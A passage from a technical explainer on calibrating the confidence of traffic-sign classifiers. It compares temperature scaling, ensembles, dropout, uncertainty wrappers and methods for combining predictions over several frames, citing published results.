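| Temperature | Logits after division | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.614 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 2.67, 1.33, 0 | 0.750 | 0.486 |

The loss is lowest at T = 2, where the confidence equals the accuracy of 0.867. The signed gap falls from +0.115 to zero. At T = 3 the classifier would be underconfident.

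Dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Some other methods can change the predicted class. Histogram binning, for instance, replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin, and it sometimes changed the predicted class when Guo and colleagues applied it class by class.

Their results for image classifiers, measured with 15 bins, include the following:

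| Images | Network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| 100 kinds of object | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| 200 bird species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| 196 car models | ResNet, 50 layers | 4.30% | 2.35% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% | 0.17% |

Temperature scaling was consistently good on images, but histogram binning did better on the car models, with an ECE of 1.74%. Guo and colleagues' claim that temperature scaling outperformed all other methods on images is therefore slightly too strong. More flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling, which computes each new logit from a weighted sum of all the old ones, raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 25.49%, because it has so many parameters that it fits the noise in a small calibration set. For the 43 classes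 of GTSRB, it would need 1,892 parameters, while temperature scaling needs one.

A single temperature cannot correct gaps of different sizes between confidence and accuracy, though. The classifier described earlier gives common and rare signs the same confidence, although it is much less accurate on the rare ones. Raising the temperature lowers its confidence on both, but rare signs barely affect the fitted temperature, so the classifier remains overconfident on them. The evaluator should repeat the per-class measurements after scaling and not rely on the improved overall ECE.

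### Why a temperature fitted on known signs may fail on unknown ones

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test images all come from the same distribution. The calibration set contains only known signs, so the best temperature depends only on how often the classifier is right about those. In the example, T = 2 works because 867 of the 1,000 crops with those logits show a "30". If a tram warning, which is not a known sign, produces the same logits of 8, 4 and 0, its confidence also falls to 0.867, but the answer is always wrong. A temperature of about 20 would lower its confidence to 0.40, but it would do the same to every known sign with those logits.

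Rain can cause the same problem with signs that do have a right answer. If accuracy at those logits falls to 0.70 in heavy rain, a temperature fitted in dry weather leaves a signed gap of +0.167. Adding rainy crops to the calibration set would raise the temperature but make the classifier underconfident in dry weather.

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to temperature scaling in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*. They illustrate it with two photographs that a 56-layer network classified. The network classified one correctly, with a confidence that rounds to 1.0. It misclassified the other with a confidence of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th.

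The logits distinguished the two photographs much better. Akhavan Attar and colleagues summed the exponentials of all the logits and took the logarithm, which gave 32.49 for the easy photograph and 14.08 for the difficult one. This number reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The "30" and the tram warning in the first section's example had equal confidence, but the same calculation separates them, giving 4.14 for logits of 4, 2 and 0 and −2.86 for logits of −3, −5 and −7.

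The values also tended to be lower for harder-to-classify images across the whole test set, which is stronger evidence than two chosen photographs. The measure can still fail on an unknown image that produces large logits, and common types of network can be expected to produce large logits for images far from the training data.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks make predictions with almost 100% confidence on sufficiently extreme inputs.

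The proof relies on the network's function being piecewise linear, which follows from each ReLU unit being linear on either side of zero. The input space is divided into a finite number of regions with straight boundaries, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it moves outwards in a straight line, crosses a limited number of boundaries and then stays in one region. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds all the others, and the differences grow without limit.

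The theorem says that for almost any input x and any ε above zero, however small, there are a factor α and a class k such that

confidence in class k at αx ≥ 1 − ε

and this confidence tends to 1 as α goes to infinity. It requires three conditions:

- The logits are a piecewise linear function of the input. This holds for networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or the similar leaky ReLU, including networks with max or average pooling.
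- In no region do two classes have identical weights. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.
- The input can grow without limit.

"Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate.

An example with two classes and a single input number x shows how quickly confidence rises. Suppose the training data lies between −1 and 1 and the logit difference is 3x. The confidence for positive x is then 1/(1 + exp(−3x)), which is 0.953 at x = 1, the edge of the training data, and 0.9999 at x = 3, where there is no training data. Temperature scaling with T = 2 reduces the logit difference to 1.5x and the confidence at x = 3 to 0.989, but the confidence still reaches 0.9999 at x = 6, so the correction only moves the overconfidence further from the training data.

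Hein and colleagues also analysed an exception, radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to stored training examples. When an input is far from every stored example, all the logits approach zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

The third condition fails for photographs because a camera stores each pixel value within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so nobody can make an image a thousand times brighter. Hein and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem does not directly apply to images, and tested what happens within the permitted range. They multiplied random noise until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident, then reduced every value above 1 to 1. For a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the median multiplier was 8.1. After the values were reduced, the network was still more than 95% confident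 on 99.9% of the noise images.

So a network can be extremely confident about images with legal pixel values and no recognizable content, but a sign detector would not normally pass on anything like them. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values end up at the maximum, so the result looks more like a badly overexposed camera image than an unfamiliar sign. A crop of a "40" is close to the training data in brightness, colour and shape, and little about it follows from the theorem.

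### When unknown signs share features with known ones

A rival explanation is that different images can produce nearly the same features, which are the internal values that a network's earlier layers extract from an image. The last layer computes the logits from these features, so it cannot distinguish such images. According to the summary in *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026), *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) found this overlap to be a more important cause of failure than growing confidence far from the data.

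Overlap could arise with the speed limits in GTSRB, for example, because none of them contains the digit 4, so training never required the network to develop a feature for it. A "40" has the same red ring, white background and final zero as speed limits the network was trained on, and its first digit may produce only a weak or misleading response. If the resulting features resemble those of a "60", the network will classify the sign as "60" with the confidence that a real "60" would get. Raising the temperature would lower that confidence, but it would also lower the confidence for real "60" signs.

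The same paper gives a reason why softmax confidence often works better than the theorem suggests. Unknown images tend to lack the details that the network uses to distinguish classes, so their features are weaker. Weak features usually produce small logit differences and therefore lower confidence.

Confidence should be highest on the strangest images if distance from the data is the main cause, and on images that look like known classes if overlap is. The measurements by Hein and colleagues support both explanations to some extent. A network trained on handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 0.821 on handwritten letters, some of which, such as "o" and "i", can look exactly like digits. Its mean confidence was lower on grey photographs (0.492) and noise (0.463), as expected if overlap is the main cause. But the network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles was more confident on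 noise (0.825) than on photographs of other objects (0.764), which fits the distance explanation better.

For a sign classifier, overlap is probably the more important of the two, because the detector has already removed most images that look nothing like a sign.

### Training for low confidence on unfamiliar images

If networks are confident on images unlike their training data because nothing in training keeps that confidence low, developers can add such images to training and penalize confidence on them. Hein and colleagues did this with artificial noise. Half of each training batch consisted of normal training images. The other half consisted of random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled, which were then blurred and restored to full contrast. For the noise images, the loss was the logarithm of the highest class probability, so training pushed the network to spread probability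 evenly over the classes.

A network trained this way had low confidence on ordinary noise but could still be overconfident on slightly altered noise. When Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the point of highest confidence, the network trained on animals and vehicles had a mean confidence of 0.985 at the points they found. They therefore added the search to training. For every noise image, the program takes 40 small steps towards higher confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3, and then penalizes the confidence at the final point. After this training, the mean confidence found by a longer search was 0.112, close to the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes.

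The effect on other images depended strongly on how similar they were to the known ones:

| Network trained on | Test images | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, training with searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | The same ten kinds (known) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Animals and vehicles | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
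| Animals and vehicles | 100 other kinds of object | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| House numbers | House numbers (known) | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 0.732 | 0.435 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.654 | 0.239 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.752 |

Confidence on known images barely changed, so the method's low values did not come from lowering confidence on all images. Error rates also stayed about the same. But the training had no effect on photographs of other objects and only a small effect on letters. These cases most resemble an unknown sign among known ones.

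Hein and colleagues did not test traffic signs. Going by the table, their method would probably lower a sign classifier's confidence on overexposed or meaningless crops but do little about a "40". To lower confidence on a "40", the developer would need training images closer to the real problem. Hein and colleagues mention a parallel approach that uses large collections of real images instead of noise, and Masana and colleagues used a fifth of their sign classes as examples of unknown signs. A developer who trains with some classes as unknown signs needs to test the network on other unknown classes, because low confidence on the first set shows only that the training worked on those classes.

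The theorem also still holds after the training. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the network trained on animals and vehicles, but stayed at 9.9 for the one trained on 100 kinds of object.

### Deep ensembles

Another approach checks whether separately trained networks agree. To build a deep ensemble, the developer trains the same type of network several times from different random starting weights. For each image, the software averages the softmax probabilities of all the networks and picks the class with the highest average.

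Suppose three networks classify a "40", for which they have no class:

| | "30" | "60" | "80" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Network 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Network 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The three networks choose different classes, with confidences of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.70, so the ensemble's confidence is only 0.42. On known signs, all three have learned the right answer from the data and usually agree, so averaging lowers confidence only slightly. On unknown signs, the data does not determine the answer, and each network's choice may depend on its random initialization. But if all three classify an unknown sign as "30" with a confidence of 0.96, the ensemble is just as overconfident as its members. Shared features make such agreement more likely.

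*A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020), a review for autonomous vehicles, cites studies in which ensembles gave better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than dropout, and were more robust when the test data differed from the training data. The review proposes ensembles as the new standard method. On traffic signs, Meding and colleagues also found that ensembles were better than single networks at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

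Averaging the networks' outputs can make an ensemble underconfident on known signs. The ensemble's confidence on an image can never be higher than the average of its members' confidences, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If each network has a mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.95, the ensemble might have a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.96, making it underconfident by 0.02 even though every member was calibrated. The developer should therefore fit the temperature to the averaged output and check the signed gap again.

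An ensemble may have a lower ECE than a single network only because nobody fitted a temperature to the single network. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) shows that common metrics, including the Brier score and calibration metrics, can rank different models unreliably, and recommends comparing models by their log-likelihood after calibration.

The same paper found that averaging one network's predictions over several altered copies of the image was a surprisingly strong alternative. The alterations must not change a traffic sign's meaning, so small shifts are suitable but mirroring is not, because it would turn "keep right" into "keep left".

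The main drawback is computing time. Five networks running one after another would take about 100 milliseconds per crop on the embedded computer used by Mishra and colleagues.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, the same image gives a slightly different output on every run, and the software can average these outputs as if they came from an ensemble. This requires training only one network, but each run takes time.

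Runs of test-time dropout are less independent than separately trained networks, because they all use parts of the same set of weights. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) reports that the difference between dropout and ensembles may arise because variational methods, which are related to test-time dropout, explore small variations around one solution to the training problem, whereas ensembles find solutions that are far apart.

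The two-class example shows how this can fail. Suppose switching off different units changes the logit difference from 3x to 2x in one run and 4x in another. At x = 3, logit differences of 2x, 3x and 4x give confidences of 0.9975, 0.9999 and almost exactly 1, so the average is still 0.999. The slope varies, but the predicted class stays the same. An ensemble would fail in the same way if the logit difference had the same sign in all its members. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) likewise found, in a two-dimensional toy example, that dropout did not give high uncertainty on OOD inputs.

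Real images may give different results. Jiwani and colleagues cite comparisons on text where dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates, but a single softmax output was competitive and sometimes better, with much less computation. Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2020) note that work on uncertainty methods usually focuses on in-distribution data, so a supplier who relies on dropout should also report the classifier's confidence on unknown signs.

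### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper leaves the classifier as it is and estimates the probability of an error from the conditions in which the car is driving. The Fraunhofer researchers developed it because they did not want to depend on the network's own confidence. It has four parts:

1. The quality model collects measurements that affect how readable the sign is, such as rain or fog.
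2. The quality impact model converts these into an upper limit on the error rate.
3. The scope model collects information about where and how the car is being used, such as its GPS position.
4. The scope compliance model estimates the probability that this use lies outside the conditions for which the developer built the classifier.

Kläs and Jöckel's Fraunhofer poster, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, gives the example of a classifier trained for German roads that reports "50" with 99.99% confidence. The wrapper's upper limit on the probability of error is 0.2% in Mannheim in dry weather and 1.7% there with 7 millimetres of rain per hour. The limit is 100% with New York coordinates because the classifier is outside its intended area.

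For the last figure, Kläs and Sembach deliberately assume the worst case, that the answer is never correct outside the intended scope, because nobody can collect representative data for every possible misuse. The probability of a correct answer is then the probability of being within scope times the probability of being right there. If the error limit for rain is 1.7% and the car is within scope with a probability of 98%, the combined error limit is 1 − 0.98 × 0.983, or 3.7%.

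The quality impact model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there more than 5 millimetres of rain per hour?". Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which stands for one combination of conditions. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, the Fraunhofer team limited each path to eight questions. The team built the tree on the training data, counted the classifier's errors in each leaf on separate calibration data, and then merged leaves until each had at least 200 images.

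The wrapper's 99.9% limit lies further above the observed error rate when a leaf contains fewer images. A leaf with 10 errors among 1,000 images has an observed rate of 1% and a limit of about 2.4%. With no errors among 200 images, the limit is still 3.4%, and a limit of 0.2% requires about 3,450 error-free images.

These calculations assume that the images are independent, but frames from the same track are not. Suppose a leaf's 200 images came from 20 series of ten frames, and the classifier got each series entirely right or entirely wrong. Even if it got all 20 right, they could not support an error limit below 29%. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the 99.9% confidence level suggests. The wrapper still showed almost no overconfidence on the test tracks.

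High error estimates are enough to produce such caution, so it matters how well the wrapper separates easy images from difficult ones. An estimator that gave every image the average error rate of 7.89% would have had a Brier score of 0.0726, not much worse than the wrapper's 0.0661. The wrapper's resolution was 0.0075, about a tenth of the possible maximum. Knowing the weather and the state of the camera therefore helped little in predicting which answers would be wrong.

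The benchmark included neither softmax confidence nor ensembles, so it does not show whether wrappers are better than either. It compared the wrapper only with other ways of combining frames. Another Fraunhofer paper, *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023), notes that ensembles, unlike wrappers, provide no probabilistic guarantees, but that does not make their estimates less accurate. A fair test would run raw softmax confidence, temperature scaling, an ensemble and a wrapper on the same tracks and report resolution and overconfidence for each, with the same grouping.

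It would also have to include unknown signs, which the basic wrapper handles badly. A "40" in Mannheim can meet every condition for a low error estimate, because the car is in the right country, the weather is dry and the image is sharp. The wrapper would then report an error probability below 0.2% for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) extends the scope check to the images themselves. It compares the statistical distribution of images from the road with that of the training images, using GTSRB as its example. This can reveal that a car has entered an area with different signs. But comparing distributions requires several images, so a single unfamiliar sign among many known ones is likely to go unnoticed.

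The tree also makes the error estimate jump. If it separates conditions at 5 millimetres of rain per hour, the estimate can increase several-fold between 4.9 and 5.1. Gerber and colleagues smoothed these jumps with five alternative methods, but all were harder to interpret and took more computing time.

### Newer architectures and recalibration

Guo and colleagues and Hein and colleagues tested network designs from 2018 or earlier. Many newer models are transformers, which relate the parts of an input to each other through a mechanism called attention. The ReLU theorem does not cover transformers, because attention is not a piecewise linear function, but they may still be just as confident on unfamiliar inputs.

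*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction applied after training. It also wrongly states that Guo and colleagues demonstrated overconfidence in transformers. Their 2017 experiments used convolutional and recurrent networks and a simple network that averages word representations.

Jiwani and colleagues found confident errors in a transformer, though on medical text. Their model searched patient records for biomarkers, such as the oestrogen receptor ("ER"). In a sentence about a patient admitted to the emergency room, it labelled "ER" as a biomarker with a probability of 0.999. A confidence threshold would not have caught this error. They trained a decision tree on the probabilities of both the word and its neighbours, which removed between 50% and 90% of the false detections, depending on the model. Like the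 wrapper, this correction uses information beyond the confidence of a single answer.

Newer models are not always overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports language models that are underconfident. If a sign classifier is underconfident, the best temperature is below 1, which raises its confidence on every image, including images of unknown signs. A correction that improves calibration on known signs can therefore make the car accept more unknown ones.

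## Confidence over several frames of the same sign

The corrections described so far change the confidence for one crop at a time, but a car approaching a sign collects many crops and acts on a combined answer. The rule that combines the predictions produces a new confidence, which can be too high or too low even if the confidence for each frame was right. An evaluator who measures only single frames will miss this error.

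### Multiplying, taking the lowest and taking the highest

Suppose an estimator gives three frames of a sign error probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* compares three simple rules for turning such values into one, where u(i) is the error probability for frame i:

| Rule | Formula | Combined error probability |
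|---|---|---|
| Multiply | u(1) × u(2) × u(3) | 0.001 |
| Take the lowest | min[u(1), u(2), u(3)] | 0.05 |
| Take the highest | max[u(1), u(2), u(3)] | 0.20 |

The same three frames therefore give a confidence of 0.999, 0.95 or 0.80.

Taking the lowest estimate is safe only if no estimate is too low. If the true error probability is 0.10 in every frame and the estimates scatter around it, the lowest of ten estimates will nearly always be below 0.10. Taking the highest estimate overstates the error probability, because one blurred frame from far away sets the value for the whole approach to the sign, however many sharp frames follow.

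Multiplying the frames' error probabilities gives the probability that all three frames are wrong, if their errors are independent. If all three are classified as "30", the result of 0.001 is about right. But the formula also gives 0.001 if the third frame is classified as "80" and the majority result is still "30". In that case, if the errors are independent and the only classes are "30" and "80", both equally common, the probability that "30" is wrong is 0.023, because the third frame is evidence against it.

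### When one cause spoils every frame

The errors in a track are rarely independent. Suppose one sign in 20 is so dirty that the classifier misreads it in every frame, and the classifier reads all the other signs correctly in every frame. An error probability of 0.05 per frame is then correct on average. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.000125 after three frames and about one in ten trillion after ten, yet the car still misreads one sign in 20. The combined estimate is extremely overconfident even though the single-frame estimates were calibrated.

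The Fraunhofer experiment with GTSRB tracks shows how strong this dependence can be. After each frame, the software took a majority vote over all the answers so far and broke ties in favor of the most recent answer. The classifier misread 7.89% of single frames in these ten-frame tracks. The vote was wrong in 5.57% of cases on average over the ten steps, and in 3.69% after the tenth frame. If the errors had been independent, at least five of ten frames would have been wrong in less than 0.06% of tracks, so the actual error rate after ten frames was more than 60 times the rate expected from independent errors. Part of this dependence comes from the simulation, which gave all frames of a track the same weather and dirt, but a real dirty sign also stays dirty as the car approaches.

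Software can also multiply the class probabilities themselves. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) does this for animals that a tracker follows through a video. For each class, it multiplies the previous probability by the new one, then divides by the sum of these products over all classes. The method assumes that the frames are independent once the true class is known.

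If there are two classes and each of ten frames gives "30" a probability of 0.7, multiplying the probabilities for each class and normalizing gives "30" a combined probability of 0.9998. That confidence is justified if each frame adds new evidence. If all ten frames show the same smudge, the later frames add little information, and a confidence near 0.7 would be right.

The formula also leaves out how common each class is. A calibrated classifier that receives an unreadable crop should output the class frequencies, say 0.7 for "30" and 0.3 for "80". Ten such crops contain no information about the sign, but the formula again returns 0.9998 for "30".

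### Averaging frames in the Zenseact study

Averaging the class probabilities over the frames is more cautious. Meding and colleagues tested this on traffic signs with ResNet-18 networks trained on single crops from ZOD. The test used about 30,000 tracks of 11 frames at 15 frames per second, so each track covers two-thirds of a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 9 metres in that time.

The "deep ensemble spread over time" was designed to give the benefits of a deep ensemble without its computing time. A normal ensemble of five networks needs 55 network runs for 11 frames. The spread ensemble runs one network per frame and switches networks between frames, so it needs only 11 runs, although the car must store all five networks. Every method in the study used temperature scaling, with temperatures fitted on single frames.

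| Method | Network runs per track | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one random frame | 1 | 94.85% | 0.21% | 87.42% |
| One network, average of 11 frames | 11 | 97.34% | 2.88% | 87.70% |
| Five networks in turn, average | 11 | 97.60% | 2.25% | 89.53% |
| Five networks on every frame, average | 55 | 97.64% | 2.25% | 89.41% |
| One network with dropout, average | 11 | 97.10% | 4.03% | 85.52% |

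The spread ensemble matched the full one on accuracy and ECE with a fifth of the computation. On rare classes, which had only 625 test tracks, averaging frames gained a single network 0.28 points, less than the variation between training runs. Using several networks added almost 2 points.

Averaging also raised the single network's ECE more than tenfold, from 0.21% on random frames to 2.88%. Meding and colleagues suggest that this happened because averaging lowers confidence and because they had fitted the temperature on single frames. It follows from their figures that most of the error is underconfidence. Accuracy on random frames was 94.85%, so with an ECE of 0.21%, mean confidence was at most 95.06%. Averaging frames, like averaging networks, can't raise mean confidence, but accuracy rose to 97.34%. The combined answers were therefore underconfident by at least about 2.3 points on average.

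Wu and Gales (2021) showed in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that, under certain conditions, if the average of several calibrated networks is also calibrated, it cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. The same limit applies to frames, so averaging calibrated predictions from single frames can't improve accuracy without making the combined prediction underconfident. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. For example, a classifier with a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.95 on single frames could end up with 0.965 for both after averaging. The underconfidence from averaging would then offset the overconfidence on single frames, but only for tracks of a similar length and quality.

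In *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time*, the master's thesis behind the study, Bodin and Meding (2023) also measured the networks without temperature scaling. Scaling improved the single network's ECE on single frames but worsened it on tracks. The network was overconfident on single frames, so the fitted temperature lowered its confidence, and averaging over the frames of a track lowered it further.

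They also found that the average over a track was no more accurate than the last frame alone. The gain from 94.85% to 97.34% is therefore relative to a randomly chosen frame. The sign is usually largest in the last frame, and a person had drawn the box around it there. In the ten earlier frames, a tracker located the sign automatically and sometimes lost it, and other cars or branches sometimes covered it. In a moving car, a lorry can cover the sign in the newest frame, so averaging still protects against single bad frames. But a test of any rule for combining frames should compare it with using the newest frame alone.

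Averaging confidence over several frames can still produce overconfidence if the software ignores the frames with a different result. The system of Mishra and colleagues averages only the confidences of the frames that voted for the winning class. Suppose the classifier reads three frames as "30" with a confidence of 0.90 and two as "80" with 0.95. The mean confidence of the winning votes is 0.90. The mean probability of "30" over all five frames is at most 0.56, because it is at most 0.05 in each of the two frames read as "80".

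### Unlisted signs over several frames

Averaging often usefully lowers confidence on signs outside the known classes. In the thesis, one network had a mean entropy of 1.19 bits on single frames of ZOD's "NotListed" signs, without temperature scaling. Averaging the same network's outputs over a track raised this to 2.10 bits, about as much as running five networks on a single frame (2.04 bits). This is probably because the network's prediction for an unfamiliar sign changes as the sign gets larger. If it assigns 0.9 to "30" in one frame and 0.9 to "no overtaking" in the next, neither class can average more than 0.5 over the two frames.

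Meding and colleagues fitted a separate entropy threshold for each method to tell listed from unlisted signs. The two error rates in the table follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that they report, if unlisted signs count as the class to detect:

| Method, averaged over the track | Accuracy | Unlisted signs accepted | Listed signs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.895 | 9.5% | 11% |
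| One network, temperature scaling | 0.916 | 9.4% | 8% |
| Five networks in turn | 0.919 | 7.8% | 8% |
| Five networks on every frame | 0.919 | 8.1% | 8% |

The spread ensemble was clearly better than the unscaled single network, but temperature scaling the single network removed most of the difference. The remaining 0.003 corresponds to about 44 of roughly 14,700 tracks, which is too small a difference to justify an ensemble on its own.

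The published figures also imply that about a third of the test tracks showed unlisted signs. On a road where only 50 of 1,000 signs are unlisted, the spread ensemble with the same threshold would reject 46 of them, but also almost 80 listed signs. The developer would probably choose a higher threshold there, even though the system would then accept more unlisted signs.

Temperature scaling therefore helped a single network detect unlisted signs but made it more underconfident on tracks of known ones. A developer can avoid this trade-off by using entropy to reject unlisted signs and separately recalibrating the confidence of the remaining answers.

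Averaging doesn't help when the network gives the same wrong answer in every frame. Bodin and Meding found that some unlisted signs had an entropy close to zero even after averaging. Some of these were mislabeled and belonged to a listed class. Others were weight, height and length limits, which have the same red ring, white background and black digits as many speed limits. If the classifier reads a "5.5 t" weight limit as "50" with a confidence of 0.99 in all 11 frames, the average is still 0.99, and multiplying the probabilities and renormalizing would push it even closer to 1.

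A camera fault can have the same effect. When Bodin and Meding darkened the crops or removed their contrast until nothing was visible, every method except dropout was overconfident. Eleven black crops all produce the same output, so the average is as confident as the output for a single frame. Switching networks between frames, as the spread ensemble does, may not help, because the full ensemble was also overconfident on such images.

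### An uncertainty wrapper that uses the whole track

The Fraunhofer team's solution is to estimate the error rate of the combined answer from data. The basic uncertainty wrapper looks only at the conditions in the current frame, such as rain or blur. The timeseries-aware version also stores the earlier answers and error estimates for the same sign, and adds four features of the track:

- The ratio is the share of frames so far that agree with the current majority answer.
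- The length is the number of frames so far.
- The size is the number of different classes among the answers.
- The cumulative certainty is the sum of 1 − u(i) over all frames that agree with the majority answer. Frames that disagree count as zero.

Suppose four frames give the answers "30", "80", "30" and "30", with error probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The ratio is 0.75, the length is 4, the size is 2 and the cumulative certainty is 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 2.70. The wrapper's decision tree uses these features alongside the conditions in the current frame, and now counts errors in the majority answer. These counts come from real votes over complete tracks, so they include the effect of errors that share a cause, and the method does not need to assume that errors are independent.

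For calibration and testing, the team took ten successive frames from each of the GTSRB tracks set aside for the purpose. All the combining methods used the same majority vote and differed only in the error probability that they attached to it:

| Error probability | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wrapper, single frames without a vote | 0.0661 | 0.00094 | 0.000007 |
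| Vote, basic wrapper's value for the newest frame | 0.0498 | 0.00112 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, values multiplied | 0.0490 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest value | 0.0481 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, highest value | 0.0588 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, track wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.00101 | 0.0 |

Multiplying the frames' uncertainties produced over 30 times as much overconfidence as taking the lowest one. Taking the highest almost eliminated overconfidence but was too cautious to be useful. Its Brier score of 0.0588 was worse than the 0.0526 that would result from giving every vote the average error rate of 5.57%.

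The track wrapper had the best Brier score and no measurable overconfidence. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the team calibrated it on the results of votes and did not recalibrate the three simple rules. According to the published components of the Brier score, perfect recalibration would remove the unreliability and leave scores of 0.0346 for the track wrapper, 0.0434 for multiplying and 0.0466 for the lowest value. The wrapper would still have the best score, but multiplying would come second. Multiplying ranks the answers fairly well by risk, even though its values are far too low as probabilities.

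The ratio alone lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370, which is 90% of the wrapper's total improvement. The ratio and the cumulative certainty together performed as well as all four features. A developer who does not want to build a wrapper could therefore start by recording what share of the frames agree and measuring the error rate for each share.

The wrapper gave an error limit of 0.72% for 65.9% of the answers, at a confidence level of 99.9%. Like the basic wrapper's limits, this one assumes that images of the same sign are independent. If each of the 392 calibration signs counted as one observation, the limit could not be below 1.7%, even with no errors.

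The track features do not solve the basic wrapper's problem with unknown signs, and the test included no such signs. If the classifier labels an unknown "40" sign as "60" in all ten frames, the ratio is 1 and the cumulative certainty is high, so the wrapper will probably report a very low error probability.

### Recalibrating the combined answer

A developer can also correct the combined confidence with a temperature. The combined answer has no logits, but the logarithms of its probabilities can take their place. If p(k) is the combined probability for class k, the corrected value is

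q(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / [p(1)^(1/T) + … + p(K)^(1/T)]

If two classes have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, a temperature of T = 0.85 raises the confidence from 0.95 to 0.97, which is roughly the correction that the averaged Zenseact tracks need. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) calls averaging first and calibrating afterwards "pool-then-calibrate".

The evidence for fitting the temperature to the combined output comes mainly from ensembles. On single frames, Bodin and Meding measured an ECE of 0.82% for five networks with a separate temperature each, and 0.28% with one temperature fitted to the ensemble. Whether that temperature is applied before or after averaging seems to matter less. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found only small differences in log-likelihood between the two, mostly in favour of scaling first. However, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration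 in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling first can change which class has the highest average. Scaling afterwards is simpler for a traffic sign system because it keeps that class, and therefore the displayed sign, the same.

More recent work on sequences comes mainly from other fields and shows that the direction of the calibration error is hard to predict. *EV9V* (2026), a benchmark of heart ultrasound videos, fits one temperature per model to the probabilities for whole videos. Its own model was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 89.9% and an accuracy of 93.99%, and needed a temperature of 0.72. The paper attributes this to the way the model's output layer calculates probabilities. Two other networks were overconfident, with mean confidences of 96.6% and 94.9% and accuracies of 94.41% and 94.22%, and needed temperatures above 1. A developer who assumed that video predictions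 are always underconfident, and lowered the temperature to correct for it, would have made these two networks more overconfident.

Another approach gives frames different weights. *SeqLoc* (2026), a method for locating a camera from a series of images, uses entropy to measure how informative each frame is and adjusts the frame's probabilities accordingly before combining them. Without this step, a few ambiguous frames can make a good estimate less precise or pull it away from the true position. For signs, such weights would reduce the influence of distant, blurred crops. But they would give full influence to a confident wrong answer about an unknown sign, so the developer would also have to test them on unknown signs.

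One temperature may not suit tracks of every length. For example, if the software multiplies class probabilities and each frame gives "30" a probability of 0.7, a temperature of T = 5 that suits tracks of ten frames gives a corrected confidence of 0.84 after ten frames. After two frames it gives only 0.58, which is lower than the 0.7 from a single frame. Averaged probabilities change less with track length, but the evaluator should still check short and long tracks separately.

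For a system that combines frames, the evaluation proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the combining rule and the moment at which the car uses the answer. In the system of Mishra and colleagues, this is when the software locks a label, which can happen well before the last frame.
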